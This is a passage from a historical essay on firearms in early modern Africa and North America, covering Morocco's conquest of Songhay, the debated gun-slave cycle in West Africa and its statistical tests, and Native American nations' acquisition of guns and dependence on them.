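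By 1578, Morocco could beat a European army in open battle. The victory is good evidence of parity on land, but the Moroccans had more men and were fighting at home. Sebastian had also marched inland, out of reach of the ships' guns that had supported earlier Portuguese attacks. Burke argues in *The Sixteenth-Century World War and the Roots of the Modern World* that Moroccan resistance pushed Iberian expansion across the Atlantic and around Africa instead. The 1578 battle came too late to cause that shift, because the Portuguese had reached India eighty years earlier.

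### Why attack Songhay?

Ransoms for Portuguese prisoners made al-Mansur rich, but according to Plummer's popular account, *The Battle of Tondibi*, he soon spent the money on his court, a new palace and his army. Kaba (1981), in *Archers, Musketeers, and Mosquitoes*, argues that he then wanted to regain control of the West African gold trade, much of which no longer passed through North Africa. Al-Mansur also claimed to be caliph, the rightful leader of all Muslims, but Kaba doubts that religion was a strong motive. Songhay's rulers were already Muslim, and the army took no scholars with it.

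The Moroccan historian al-Ifrani preserved a summary of the debate at court. Al-Mansur's officials objected that none of the great earlier dynasties had attempted such a march. He replied that merchants crossed the desert regularly, and that earlier rulers could expand into Spain and Algeria, where Spaniards and Turks now blocked the way. He added that Songhay's soldiers had only spears and javelins and could not withstand muskets.

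Two earlier failures suggest that distance was the greater problem. García Gómez reports that Morocco sent an expedition of supposedly 20,000 men against Timbuktu in 1584, and that most of them died of hunger and thirst. The next year 200 Moroccan gunmen occupied the salt mine at Taghaza, in the middle of the Sahara. The Songhay used another mine about 150 kilometres farther south, and the gunmen went home.

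### Judar's army

In 1590 al-Mansur sent a much smaller force of picked men. Its commander, Judar Pasha, was a eunuch from the kingdom of Granada who had grown up in the palace and had led tax-collecting expeditions but never a war. An anonymous Spaniard with good information from Morocco described the army in 1591. His report gives one set of figures in the text and another in a list at the end:

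| | Text | List |
|---|---|---|
| Arquebusiers on foot | 1,000 renegades and 1,000 Andalusians | 2,000 |
| Mounted arquebusiers | 500 | 500 |
| Arab lancers | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Others | 1,000 servants and 70 Christian captives | 1,000 camel drivers and 600 sappers |
| Total | 5,070 | 5,600 |

The renegades were Christians who had converted to Islam, and the Andalusians were Muslims whose families came from Spain. The two versions agree that there were 4,000 fighting men and that 2,500 of them had guns. That is more than three-fifths, compared with perhaps a quarter of the Japanese who invaded Korea in 1592. The French officer de Castries points out in his 1923 study of the expedition that only the 1,500 lancers were recruited in Morocco itself.

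Al-Sa'di, writing a history of the region in Timbuktu in the 1650s, says Judar had 3,000 musketeers and twice as many other people. His figure for guns is close to that of the Spaniard, who is the better witness on this point because he wrote in the year of the battle. They differ more on the number of camp followers, whom both had less reason to count.

The army took six stone-throwing mortars and several cannon small enough for one camel to carry two. It also took 300 quintals of gunpowder, or about 14 tonnes. That is over five kilograms for every man with a gun, so al-Mansur evidently did not expect his men to find powder across the Sahara.

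### The desert and the battle

Judar left Marrakesh on 16 October 1590 with at least 8,000 camels and reached the river Niger on 28 February 1591, after 135 days. The route covered roughly 2,000 kilometres, and on its worst stretch the wells were 80 kilometres apart. De Castries thought that half the men died on the way, and another French historian, Delafosse, put the loss at two-thirds. García Gómez estimates that Judar had about 2,000 men for the battle. If the losses fell evenly across his troops, he had around 1,000 guns left.

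The two armies met at Tondibi, near the Songhay capital of Gao, on about 13 March. Estimates of the Songhay army vary far more than those of Judar's:

- the *Tarikh al-Fattash*, another chronicle from the region, gives 18,000 cavalry and 9,700 infantry;
- al-Sa'di gives 12,500 cavalry and 30,000 infantry;
- Matar (2004), in *The Maliki Imperialism of Ahmad al-Mansur*, repeats a figure of 80,000.

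The lowest total is the most plausible, because the Songhay ruler, Askiya Ishaq II ("askiya" was the royal title), had only a few weeks to gather his men after a recent civil war. Even by that total, he had more than ten times as many soldiers as Judar.

Ishaq's men drove a herd of cattle towards the Moroccans to shield the soldiers behind it. In the Spanish account, Judar's troops opened their ranks and let the animals through. In the *Tarikh al-Fattash*, the gunfire frightened the cattle, which turned and trampled the Songhay lines. García Gómez finds the second version more logical. A group of chosen Songhay archers then knelt with one leg tied so that they could not run away, and kept shooting. The Songhay briefly captured a Moroccan banner, but guns and cannon eventually broke their army, and Ishaq escaped across the river.

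Songhay's archers could shoot faster than the Moroccan arquebusiers, but most of them had never faced firearms before. Plummer thinks the Songhay could have won with heavy volleys of arrows, because a bowman could reload up to thirty times faster than an arquebusier. That ratio is not credible, since he puts the arquebus at two shots a minute, which would mean the bowman shot an arrow every second.

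Songhay leadership was also weak. According to the *Tarikh al-Fattash*, a royal secretary seized the bridle of Ishaq's horse and begged him to move his men out of range and decide what to do next. The chronicler accuses the secretary of treachery, but his advice was sensible for an army under fire from guns, and the Songhay later had more success by avoiding open battle.

### Why did Songhay have so few guns?

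Caravans had carried scholars, horses and books across the Sahara between North Africa and Songhay for centuries. Weapons and Warfare's *Morocco and Songhai* claims that Muslim merchants refused to sell arms to their enemies. This is plausible for Morocco, which had quarrelled with Songhay over salt since the 1540s, but it cannot fully explain Songhay's lack of guns. Bornu, an empire near Lake Chad, had Turkish musketeers by the later sixteenth century, so guns and gunners could cross the desert to a ruler who wanted them.

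The Songhay had little reason to want firearms before 1591. Their neighbours also fought with spears and bows, so they faced none of the pressure that had made Japanese lords copy guns so quickly. History Today's *Fall of Africa's Greatest Empire* suggests that they put too much trust in their cavalry. Muskets would also have required powder, lead and people who could repair the locks.

The Songhay court probably knew something about firearms, however. Moroccan gunmen had occupied Taghaza six years before Tondibi, forcing Songhay officials to move the salt trade. The court seems to have assumed the desert would keep a whole army away, and by the time Ishaq ordered his men to block the wells, it was too late.

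### A conquest without much gold

Judar found rice, butter, honey and a few carpets in Gao, but no gold. He wrote that the royal palace was less comfortable than the house of the man in charge of the donkey caravans in Marrakesh. Ishaq offered to become al-Mansur's vassal and to pay 100,000 gold pieces, 1,000 slaves and a yearly tribute if the Moroccans withdrew. Judar, who lost 400 men to fever at Gao, thought the offer worth considering. He forwarded it to Marrakesh and moved the army to Timbuktu, which was healthier.

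Al-Mansur was furious and sent another pasha, Mahmud ben Zarqun, to finish the conquest. Mahmud had some boats built and others brought in pieces from Morocco. He defeated Ishaq again in October 1591. In 1594 he arrested the leading scholars and notables of Timbuktu and confiscated their property. An English merchant saw thirty mules loaded with gold enter Marrakesh that summer. De Castries took this as a sign that the Moroccans had reached the goldfields, but Delafosse replied that the mines were far away and that Mahmud sent only 100,000 gold pieces taken from the notables. If Delafosse is right, al-Mansur got about as much gold from three years of war as Ishaq had offered him in 1591.

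### Archers against musketeers

Kaba shows that after Ishaq's death the Songhay kept fighting from Dendi, in the south of the old empire. Their leader was the askiya Nuh, whom García Gómez mentions only in passing as a ruler the Moroccans defeated, and they fought on after Nuh's brother overthrew him in 1599. They drew the Moroccans into swamps full of flies, where disease killed men and horses, and they moved faster than the musketeers. The Moroccans lost some of their best troops in one battle in Dendi. By 1612 the musketeers refused to fight the Songhay archers.

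The people of Songhay had adapted without taking up guns in large numbers. In Dendi they no longer presented the Moroccans with a packed crowd to shoot at, as they had at Tondibi. Muskets were still better than bows in a pitched battle, but Judar's successors could no longer bring about such a battle under conditions they chose.

Kaba describes the resistance as almost national because it united different peoples against foreign rule. He points out that an askiya appointed by the Moroccans could attract only 147 men from the former royal army. The occupiers also badly harmed themselves, as governors and treasurers competed for control and officers murdered one another. Another historian, John Ralph Willis, argued that the region might have prospered if al-Mansur had not recalled the capable Judar. Kaba answers that Judar remained a leading figure there until 1599, and that the economy improved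 little even while al-Mansur was alive.

The army's guns won a small state for its soldiers, who benefited far more than the sultan across the desert. In 1612 an officer overthrew the pasha, and the sultan began to lose control of his troops. Morocco sent 400 more men in 1618 and appointed its last governor in 1632, after which the soldiers chose their own. By the end of 1660 Timbuktu had stopped naming the sultan in its prayers. The soldiers' descendants, known as the Arma, remained important there into the eighteenth century, although they eventually paid tribute to their neighbours.

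The anonymous Spaniard reported in 1591 that some people expected the expedition to ruin al-Mansur. They thought he would lose his best arquebusiers to war and disease and have to keep sending expensive reinforcements to distant forts for little or no profit. They were right about the losses and the expense, but Morocco's own crisis came only after al-Mansur died in 1603 and his sons fought over the throne.

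## Did guns drive the slave trade in West Africa?

Songhay's soldiers first encountered guns when an invading army used them. People nearer the Atlantic coast could buy guns from European ship captains, who often wanted captives in return. The Atlantic slave trade took more than 13 million enslaved Africans from the continent, and both the trade and gun sales grew rapidly from the late seventeenth century. Thomas Clarkson, a leader of the British campaign for abolition, argued that the slave trade caused Africa's wars, not the reverse. Historians still disagree about this and about how large a role guns played.

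### A slow start

The Portuguese reached the West African coast in the fifteenth century, but for almost two hundred years they and their rivals sold few guns there. In the sixteenth century, Portuguese arquebusiers went on campaign with the armies of Benin, a kingdom in what is now southern Nigeria, but Benin's own soldiers had no guns. *Firearms and warfare on the Gold and Slave Coasts* (Kea, 1971) rejects the claim, made in many books, that guns were responsible for Benin's success in that period. On the Gold Coast (now Ghana), a king of Accra in the early seventeenth century hired musketeers for about £16 each.

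Part of the reason was that the Catholic Church forbade the sale of guns to non-Christians. The matchlock was also a poor weapon for the climate. According to Reid's *Warfare in early modern Africa, c. 1450–c. 1850*, damp heat rusted the barrels, and powder and burning cords were of little use in the rainy season.

Both obstacles weakened after about 1650. Dutch and English Protestants ignored the Church's ban, and the Portuguese did the same to avoid losing trade. The Dutch and English also began to offer flintlocks, which needed no burning cord. By the early eighteenth century, flintlocks were replacing matchlocks in coastal armies, only a few years after the same change in Europe and long before the Ottomans switched. Unlike the Ottomans, coastal rulers had no gun workshops to convert and fewer old guns to replace, so they could just buy the newer type.

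Several states built armies around these weapons. Akwamu, on the Gold Coast, could raise 12,000 musketeers in the early eighteenth century. Its neighbour Asante broke free of its overlord, Denkyira, in 1701, after getting guns for itself and cutting off Denkyira's supply. By 1750 Asante claimed most of what is now Ghana. Further east, Dahomey armed drilled regiments with flintlocks and assigned boys to its soldiers for training. It sent armies every year on carefully planned campaigns, many of them to take captives.

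### Horsemen of the savannah

Guns mattered much less farther inland, on the open savannah north of the forest, where Reid finds they had little impact until the nineteenth century. Horsemen with lances, javelins, swords and bows remained the main force there. In the forest, armies fought on foot because the tsetse fly spreads a disease that kills horses.

The kingdom of Oyo, just north of the forest, could field tens of thousands of men, many of them mounted, and from the 1730s it made Dahomey pay tribute. Dahomey had muskets, but they were evidently not enough to keep it independent of a large cavalry power. Oyo also sold many slaves, so an army could supply the Atlantic trade without relying on guns.

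Inland rulers may have wanted more guns than they could get. *Warfare in Atlantic Africa, 1500-1800* (Thornton 1999) argues this for Futa Jallon, a highland state where guns were still rare in 1794. Nearly all of the neighbouring Susu, who had better access to the coast, had guns. Segu, a kingdom on the Niger, bought guns and powder steadily from the mid-eighteenth century, which suggests that Reid's date is a little late for some places.

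### How many guns, and how good?

In the early 1680s England's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 guns a year to Africa. Historians agree that sales then rose enormously, but their totals differ:

| Estimate | Area | Date | Guns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards | Gold and Slave Coasts only | By 1730 | 180,000 |
| Inikori | West Africa, excluding Congo–Loango | 1750–1807 | 283,000–394,000 |
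| Eltis and Jennings | Atlantic Africa | 1680s | 20,000 |
| Eltis and Jennings | Atlantic Africa | 1780s | 200,000 |

Inikori (1977), in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa 1750–1807*, started from English exports, which he put at 150,000 to 200,000 guns a year and took to be 45 per cent of all guns sold. That implies a total of about 333,000 to 444,000 a year, and subtracting 50,000 for the Congo–Loango coast, farther south, gives the range in the table. The English figure includes at least 50,000 guns a year from makers outside Birmingham, which Inikori called a "very conservative guess". He had some grounds for it, since one Liverpool gunmaker supplied 4,991 guns to a single slave-trading firm in five months of 1771.

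*The Import of Firearms into West Africa in the Eighteenth Century* (Richards 1980) draws on the records of the Dutch West India Company and the letters of Farmer and Galton, a large Birmingham gunmaker. Richards thinks England's share was probably higher than 45 per cent because merchants in other European ports re-exported English guns. If the share was 60 per cent and the English output figure is right, Inikori's range falls to about 200,000 to 283,000. Richards's figure for 1730 is tentative, and it is hard to reconcile with Eltis and Jennings, who estimate that only slightly more guns reached a much larger area fifty years later.

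None of these figures gives the number of working guns in West Africa, which also depends on how long each gun lasted. Buyers who took 200,000 guns a year would have had 400,000 working guns at any time if each lasted two years, or two million if each lasted ten. Nobody has a reliable figure for a gun's working life. Rust shortened it, and African blacksmiths often extended it by repairing guns.

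Most of these guns were cheap. In 1787 a flintlock musket cost 13 shillings to make and sold on the coast for 30. Better guns had walnut stocks and good iron, while others had beech stocks and probably worse iron. Many writers have described such guns as more dangerous to the owner than to the enemy, but Richards thinks they exaggerate. African buyers wanted well-made guns as well as the cheapest kind, and some guns had passed a proof test, in which the maker fired a heavy charge and checked the barrel for bulges and cracks. The test was not very strict, because makers could hammer a bulge flat and try again, and one barrel bulged eight times before it passed. Inikori rates the quality as generally low but thinks the guns mostly did what their buyers wanted.

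### The gun-slave cycle

Historians call the supposed link between the gun and slave trades the gun-slave cycle. A ruler buys guns and uses them to take captives, then sells the captives for more guns. His neighbours, now in danger, need guns too. If captives are the only thing they can sell in large numbers, they have to raid someone else to pay for guns. As Bristol Museums explains, even Africans who opposed the slave trade needed guns to protect themselves.

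The economists Gemery and Hogendorn described this in 1974 as an arms race of "raid or be raided". Suppose two neighbours would both be better off if neither bought guns. Each still does better by arming whatever the other does, because it risks enslavement if only the other is armed and can profit by attacking if the other is not. Both end up with guns and no safer than before. In an ordinary arms race, a government can pay for weapons out of taxes. Here buyers paid for guns by raiding, so even guns bought for defence created new victims and gave other peoples a reason to arm.

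Price changes strengthened the cycle. Between 1680 and 1720, according to Richards, slave prices trebled and gun prices fell sharply. In 1682 the Dutch on the Gold Coast charged as much for two long muskets as they paid for one enslaved man. In the early eighteenth century a seller could get 24 to 32 guns for one captive, although the type of gun is unrecorded. A successful raid could therefore arm far more men than before.

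Some states had ways to pay for guns besides selling captives. Denkyira also sold gold, and traders accepted ivory. But Inikori found that slave sellers asked for guns much more often than sellers of ivory or food did. He cites this as evidence against the suggestion that Africans bought guns mainly to protect crops, since farmers would then have been the keenest buyers.

### Whatley's test

A preference for guns does not prove that they produced more captives. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested the link with yearly British figures for 1699 to 1807. He separates four claims that historians often run together:

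- *Exchange*: African slave sellers preferred guns and powder to other goods.
- *Production*: more guns and powder led to more captives later.
- *Derived demand*: Africans went to war for their own reasons, and selling the captives brought in more guns.
- *Cycle*: production and derived demand reinforced each other.

Whatley compared the number of slaves that British ships bought each year with the value of British gunpowder sent to Africa and the value of all goods exchanged for slaves. He valued the goods at fixed prices, so changes in the figures reflect changes in quantity. He used gunpowder rather than guns because British customs records did not list guns separately.

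Powder shipments and slave purchases rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.80. But any two things that grow over a century will show a high correlation, even if neither affects the other. Whatley therefore used an error-correction model, which first estimates the usual long-run relation between the series and then examines what happens after a year in which one of them departs from it. In his preferred version, the departure is

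*excess powder* = ln(*powder*) − 4.39 × ln(*slaves*) + 35.29,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is zero when powder is at its usual level for that number of slaves. Over the century, a one per cent rise in slave purchases went with a rise of about 4.4 per cent in powder. When powder was above its usual level, slave purchases tended to grow the next year by 0.15 times the excess. A year with 10 per cent too much powder would thus add about 1.4 per cent to the next year's slave purchases.

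The evidence for this effect is borderline. If powder had no such effect, the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero by chance would be about 5 per cent. Whatley gave more weight to powder in years when British traders dominated the ports they used, because Africans could also sell captives taken with British powder to the French or Portuguese. This adjustment is reasonable, but without it the estimate falls to 0.12 and that probability rises to 20 per cent.

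The evidence that slave sales increased gunpowder imports is stronger than the evidence that gunpowder increased the supply of slaves. In Whatley's figures, a one per cent rise in slave purchases led to roughly 0.9 per cent more powder the next year, with further increases for another year or two. Few historians dispute this derived demand for powder.

He also estimated that, through the whole cycle, one per cent more powder raised slave exports by an average of half of one per cent over five years. His text gives the figure as 50 per cent, but this is almost certainly a slip, because his graph uses the smaller scale and his simpler regressions give 0.36 and 0.40 per cent. Even the smaller effect is important, because 10 per cent more powder would have led to about 5 per cent more captives.

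### The 17 placebo tests

More powder might have gone with more slaves simply because African slave traders were buying more of everything. To check this, Whatley replaced powder with 17 other British goods, one at a time. If powder produced captives because it was a weapon, harmless goods should show no such effect. These are his estimates, using the same weighting by British dominance:

| Goods | Effect on next year's slaves | Chance of so large a result if there were no effect |
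|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 0.15 | About 5% |
| Wrought iron | 0.18 | Under 5% |
| Glass | 0.13 | Under 5% |
| Miscellaneous manufactures | 0.10 | Under 5% |
| Other textiles | 0.22 | 5–10% |
| Iron and steel | 0.18 | About 11% |
| The other 12 goods | −0.12 to 0.09 | Over 10% |

Whatley is too generous in concluding that his result survives the tests. Four of the 17 tests reached the 10 per cent level, when one or two might have done so by luck. The result for wrought iron may support him, because the editors of the trade figures suspect that customs officers recorded guns under that heading. But glass was not used to capture people, and its result is statistically firmer than the one for powder.

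Whatley's other check is more persuasive. When a European war ended, the British government bought less powder, and makers with spare capacity sold it cheaply for the African trade. These changes in supply had nothing to do with events in Africa, yet slave purchases rose the following year by about 1.8 per cent for every 10 per cent more powder. But peace also made sailing safer for slave ships. He controls for the total quantity of goods shipped, which removes some of this problem but perhaps not all.

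### Were guns really the cause?

Guns and powder together reached about a fifth of the British goods exchanged for slaves by the end of the eighteenth century, and as much as a third on some parts of the coast, though powder alone never made up much more than a tenth. These figures weaken the objection that guns were a small part of the trade. A product's share of spending is also a poor guide to its effect, because a trader could spend far more on cloth than on powder and still depend on the powder to take captives.

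The objection that African wars had local causes is more serious. Reid finds that in West Central Africa armies were growing and wars becoming more destructive before the Atlantic slave trade expanded. Thornton argued in an earlier book that rulers bought more guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own. The Asante king Osei Bonsu told a British visitor around 1820, "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he added that he would take the gold and slaves of an insolent king he defeated. A ruler could therefore go to war for political reasons and still use what he captured to buy guns for the next war.

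In 1730, a Dutch official on the Gold Coast wrote that European guns and powder had caused "terrible wars", and that the rising price of captives encouraged Africans to renew old quarrels. He worked for a company that sold both guns and slaves, so he had little reason to invent the charge.

Powder is also an imperfect measure of guns, because Africans used it for hunting, funerals and salutes as well as for war. Whatley replies that a gun is useless without powder, and that powder spoils quickly in a humid climate, so each year's imports are a fair guide to how much people could shoot. This is a good reason to prefer powder imports to a doubtful count of guns, but they do not separate war from hunting. National totals also do not show who captured whom. The best-known gun states, Asante and Dahomey, were in regions where British traders did not dominate.

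Guns probably made the Atlantic slave trade larger in the eighteenth century, at least near the coast, though Whatley's figures leave the size of the effect uncertain. They did not start the trade, which had run for well over a century before Africans could buy many guns.

### The missing step

Portuguese gunmen helped West African armies in the sixteenth century, and some rulers were hiring musketeers by the early seventeenth. Armies in parts of the coast and forest began using guns on a mass scale between about 1690 and 1730, less than a century after Dutch and English traders began selling them in quantity. Mass use did not reach most of the savannah until the nineteenth century.

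Whether West African armies matched European ones is difficult to judge. Parrott and Ágoston note that malaria was deadly to European troops who left the coast, which protected inland states whatever weapons they had. Kea finds that European traders occasionally sold cannon but did not sell mortars or hand grenades to local merchants, and that soldiers in the region never used bayonets widely.

West Africans did not make their own guns. Whatley found no evidence of gun manufacture anywhere in West Africa in the eighteenth century, and the only local gunpowder he cites is a poor product that a traveller saw far inland in 1796. The region had skilled blacksmiths, so a lack of ironworking skill cannot fully explain this. Cheap imports probably gave smiths little reason to try, since they would have had to compete with Birmingham workshops that made guns by the thousand. Buying guns was the quickest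 way for a ruler with captives or gold to sell to arm, but it left him dependent on foreign ships for powder and exposed to European attempts to restrict sales, which culminated in the Brussels Act of 1890.

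## What did Native American nations gain and lose by adopting guns?

Like the rulers of the West African coast, the Native nations of eastern North America bought guns from Europeans and never learned to make them. They paid mostly in furs and deerskins, and in some regions in captives. The Aztecs and Incas lost their empires within a few years of meeting Spanish soldiers, but many nations farther north had a century or more to arm themselves, and several colonies competed for their trade.

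The historian Patrick Malone studied how the peoples of southern New England used guns in *The Skulking Way of War* (1991). David Silverman's *Thundersticks* (2016), which Friedemann excerpts at length in *A book review of “Thundersticks”*, covers the whole continent over about 250 years. Silverman argues that guns made some nations powerful at the expense of others, and that buying guns did not make the buyers subjects of any colony.

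### How the Mohawks got their guns

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called Iroquois, were a league of five nations in what is now New York State. The easternmost, the Mohawks, first faced guns in 1609, when the French explorer Samuel de Champlain fought beside their enemies. The Mohawks got guns of their own about a generation later. According to the *Journal of New Netherland 1647*, a Dutch account, they bought the first ones from the English for as many as twenty beaver skins each. Dutch colonists on the upper Hudson then took over the trade. The historian Kathleen DuVal writes in Literary Hub's *Indigenous Agency*, an extract from her 2024 book, that a trader could exchange those twenty skins in Europe for ten more guns. The profit was high enough that traders kept selling guns even though the penalty was death.

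French missionaries recorded how quickly the number of guns grew. In 1641 about 500 Haudenosaunee set out for Trois-Rivières, a French post on the St Lawrence. A Frenchman they had held prisoner testified that 36 of them had arquebuses and shot as well as the French, according to *The Jesuit Relations and Allied Documents*, a collection of the missionaries' reports. His count was about right, since they fired a salute of 36 to 40 shots when the governor arrived. Two years later the Jesuit Isaac Jogues, a captive in a Mohawk town, reported nearly 300 arquebuses and 700 Iroquois there in a letter printed in the *Relation of 1642-43*. The Dutch journal mentions 400 armed men.

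The share of men with guns rose from 7 per cent to more than 40 per cent in two years. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the first figure describes one expedition and the second apparently a whole nation, but both witnesses lived among the people they counted. The Mohawks had once paid tribute to some of their neighbours and now collected it from them as far as the coast, according to the journal, which O'Callaghan published in translation in *Documents Relative to the Colonial History of New York*.

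### Did guns defeat the Wendat?

The Wendat, or Huron, lived near Lake Huron and sold furs to the French. The French were afraid to arm their Native allies too well, so they traded guns only to Christian converts. By March 1644, Haudenosaunee raiders had closed the rivers to Quebec, according to the *Jesuit Relations*, and the war had worsened a famine. In 1648 and 1649 the Haudenosaunee captured several Wendat towns, and the survivors abandoned their country.

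EBSCO gives the usual explanation, that the Haudenosaunee were better armed. In *A most pernicious thing* (1994), the anthropologist Brian Given argued instead, partly from his own test firings, that Native weapons were superior to the matchlock and that early dependence on European trade was a myth. A review of the book in the Canadian Book Review Annual objects that European observers thought guns gave the Haudenosaunee an advantage over the Wendat, and that Given never explains why Native buyers wanted them. His tests also leave out the better gun, the "firelock", which struck its own spark and which the Mohawks were buying, according to the Dutch journal.

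The missionaries' reports partly support Given. Near Montreal, a Haudenosaunee band fired more than a hundred shots at some Algonquins, who were French allies, and apparently hit nobody. In another fight, ten or twelve shots pierced a canoe and wounded a man in the foot. The Algonquins, with only two or three guns, then mortally wounded two men and drove the rest ashore, but they lacked the powder to pursue them. Native fighters could also learn to limit the effect of guns. *Arms and armor of the Pequat War 1636 1637* (Naumec, 2023) finds that the Pequots of southern New England did so during a war with the Dutch in 1634.

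The Haudenosaunee had other advantages over the Wendat. Epidemics had killed about half the Wendat in the 1630s, and in March 1649 Haudenosaunee attackers entered one town before dawn, while most people were asleep. The fighting had also begun before the guns arrived. A historian writing for the Friends of Fort York, a Canadian heritage group, counted 465 recorded hostilities involving the Haudenosaunee up to 1701, and they started 354 of them. They attacked the Wendat 73 times. In all these wars, they captured between 6,000 and 7,000 people and killed 2,000 to 2,400. He concludes that they fought mainly for revenge, security and captives, many of whom they adopted to replace their own dead, and had little interest in seizing furs.

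Guns therefore did not start these wars, and disease and surprise might have been enough to win them. But guns probably helped. Musket balls went through wooden armour that stopped many arrows, and the Mohawks are unlikely to have kept paying twenty skins for a gun if it was worse than a bow.

### Guns for captives in the South-East

The advantage of having guns first is easier to see in the South-East. The Westos were refugees whom Haudenosaunee gunmen had driven from the Great Lakes. When they appeared in Virginia in 1656, the colony attacked them, lost and made peace. The Westos then traded captives and deerskins to the Virginians for guns. Many of these captives came from the missions of Spanish Florida, where people still fought with bows because the Spanish supplied few firearms.

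South Carolina's traders also bought captives from the Westos, then armed other nations to destroy the Westos. By 1682, fewer than fifty Westos were reportedly left. Between 1703 and 1705, armies of up to 1,000 Native gunmen allied with Carolina attacked the missions of the Apalachee and Timucua. Florida's governor reported, "For lack of munitions, my people were defeated." He had a motive to blame his supplies, but Apalachee refugees gave the same explanation.

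*Thundersticks* also describes the Chickasaws, who lived farther west and had guns for 700 or 800 of their 2,000 fighting men. In about ten years they killed more than 1,800 Choctaws and enslaved some 500, until the French in Louisiana began arming the Choctaws. This closely resembles the gun-slave cycle in West Africa. Silverman (2018) writes in *Shot through with Contradictions* that raids in both the North and the South-East declined only when the victims could shoot back.

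Raiders and their colonial customers enslaved as many as 50,000 people in the South-East between 1660 and 1720. The region's Native population fell from an estimated 199,000 in 1685 to 67,000 in 1730. Many died of smallpox, but the disease spread along the slave-trading routes and struck people whom the raids had left hungry and crowded into forts.

### Flintlocks and marksmanship

In the woods, the glow and smell of a matchlock's burning cord could give away a man waiting in ambush for an enemy or a deer. Fabel (1992) notes in a review of Malone's *The Skulking Way of War* that the Native peoples of New England saw the advantage of the firelock much sooner than the colonists did. By 1675 most of their men had flintlocks, according to *Skulking Way of War* (2010), a blog post on the same book. That was about 25 years before the flintlock became standard in European armies. The Haudenosaunee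 also persuaded Dutch makers to supply flintlocks half as heavy as other muskets.

Many Native men were also better shots than the colonists. According to a description of Malone's book on AbeBooks, they had hunted with bows since childhood and learned to aim at individual enemies. English commoners were generally banned from hunting, and English military training had decayed and put little value on marksmanship. Fabel thinks Malone may overstate the contrast, because four Plymouth colonists once shot enough birds in a day to feed the settlement for almost a week. But a few good bird hunters do not show that the average militiaman could shoot well.

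Native gunmen made up for the inaccuracy of smoothbore guns by shooting from cover at short range. They did not need volley fire or drill to make their guns effective, and the colonists eventually had to copy their methods.

### What they could repair and what they had to buy

In 1628 Governor William Bradford of Plymouth complained that Native gunmen had powder, bullet moulds and even spare parts, as *Fighting "Fire" With Firearms*, a study of early Virginia, recounts. Malone found similar skills in objects from a Wampanoag burial ground in southern New England. The work divided roughly as follows:

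| Need | Local work | What still came from Europeans |
|---|---|---|
| Flints | Made locally | Some ready-made flints |
| Balls and shot | Cast in moulds | Lead |
| Repairs | Common; the Wampanoags were unusually skilled | Major repairs, among the Mohawks |
| Barrels and new guns | None | Everything |
| Gunpowder | None | Everything |

Powder was the most serious gap, because every shot used some up, while a gun lasted for years. South Carolina once gave the Catawbas fifty guns with 1,000 flints, 200 pounds of powder and 400 pounds of bullets. That was four pounds of powder and eight pounds of bullets per gun, enough for 160 shots each if twenty balls weighed a pound. After that, the Catawbas needed another delivery. The English colonists also imported most of their powder, but nobody in London was trying to cut off their supply.

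### King Philip's War

In June 1675 war broke out between Plymouth Colony and the Wampanoags under Metacom, whom the colonists called King Philip. Other nations joined him, and the fighting spread across much of New England.

Frontier Partisans, a history blog, reports Silverman's finding that English traders kept the Wampanoags well supplied with arms until the war began, when the colonies succeeded in cutting off the trade. The Wampanoags had few other places to buy arms. They had traded a little with the Dutch but could no longer do so after 1674, and French goods reached them only through other Native traders.

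Metacom's side had its own stocks of guns and powder and took more from the colonial companies it ambushed. In May 1676 colonial troops attacked a camp at a waterfall on the Connecticut River where, according to an English account of the time, they wrecked two forges for mending guns and threw two large pieces of lead into the water. So almost a year into the war, Metacom's allies could still repair guns and had lead for bullets, but they were running short of powder and food, which they could not replace. Metacom had gone towards Albany the previous winter to look for allies and supplies, but the Mohawks, who bought their own powder there, attacked him and drove him back. Colonial forces killed him in August.

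Malone attributes the Native defeats in New England to smaller numbers, fewer supplies, disunity and the colonists' fortified houses. Fabel adds that these houses would have been more vulnerable if the attackers had been able to make powder and cannon.

The war that the Tuscaroras of North Carolina began in 1711 suggests that ammunition alone could not have saved Metacom. They had built up a large arsenal, and Virginia's governor thought them better supplied than his own colony. Prisoners said the Senecas, one of the five Haudenosaunee nations, had promised to bring ammunition twice a year. The Tuscaroras still lost within two years, largely to other Native nations fighting for South Carolina.

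### Pontiac's War

Farther west, the nations around the Great Lakes could turn to the French if British traders charged too much. Britain's conquest of Canada in 1760 largely ended this choice. Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, then cut back the customary gifts of gunpowder, partly because he believed men with little ammunition could not make war.

Amherst meant his policy to prevent a war, but it helped to cause one. In May 1763 Pontiac, an Odawa leader, besieged Detroit. By the end of June, warriors from several nations had captured eight other British forts, mostly by surprise or trickery.

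The captured forts contained some powder. The besiegers of Detroit also seized most of a supply convoy on Lake Erie and got help from some French residents. But they had no cannon to breach the walls, and British ships kept the garrison supplied. By autumn they were low on powder, which they also needed for the winter hunt. At the end of October they learned by letter from the French commander in the Illinois country, to the south-west, that France had made peace and would not help. Pontiac lifted the siege within days.

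The shortage helped end the siege but did not force the nations to accept Amherst's terms. Fighting continued in the Ohio country until late 1764, and Pontiac made a formal peace only in 1766. By then London had recalled Amherst, and British officials were giving presents and reopening trade.

### Dependence or bargaining?

Historians can disagree about whether Native nations were dependent, because the word can mean either that a people cannot do without a product or that a supplier can dictate terms to them.

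Native nations soon became dependent on guns. Within a generation or two, many said that their young men had lost the skill to hunt with bows and would starve without ammunition and gunsmiths. They had some reason to exaggerate when asking for supplies, but a nation without guns was clearly in danger from one that had them.

Native nations were much less dependent in the second sense while they had rival suppliers. At Trois-Rivières in 1641, the Haudenosaunee offered to "give a kick to the Dutch" if the French would provide guns. The governor refused because he did not want to abandon his Native allies. In 1654 the Mohawks told Governor Stuyvesant of New Netherland that a lack of Dutch munitions had forced them to seek supplies from the English, and he agreed to a moderate trade. Powerful Native nations later received so many guns, and so much powder and repair work, as diplomatic presents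 that they hardly had to pay for them. The Daily Beast's *Native Americans Invented Our Gun Culture* explains that buyers did best on what Silverman calls the "gun frontier", just beyond colonial settlement, where they outnumbered the colonists.

Silverman goes further, claiming that colonial states could never use Native nations' need for munitions to make them give up land. His own account of the Tuscaroras casts some doubt on this, because private creditors could threaten them even if no government could. The Tuscaroras had bought European goods on credit, and when they could no longer capture enough people to sell, they feared that traders would enslave their families and seize their territory.

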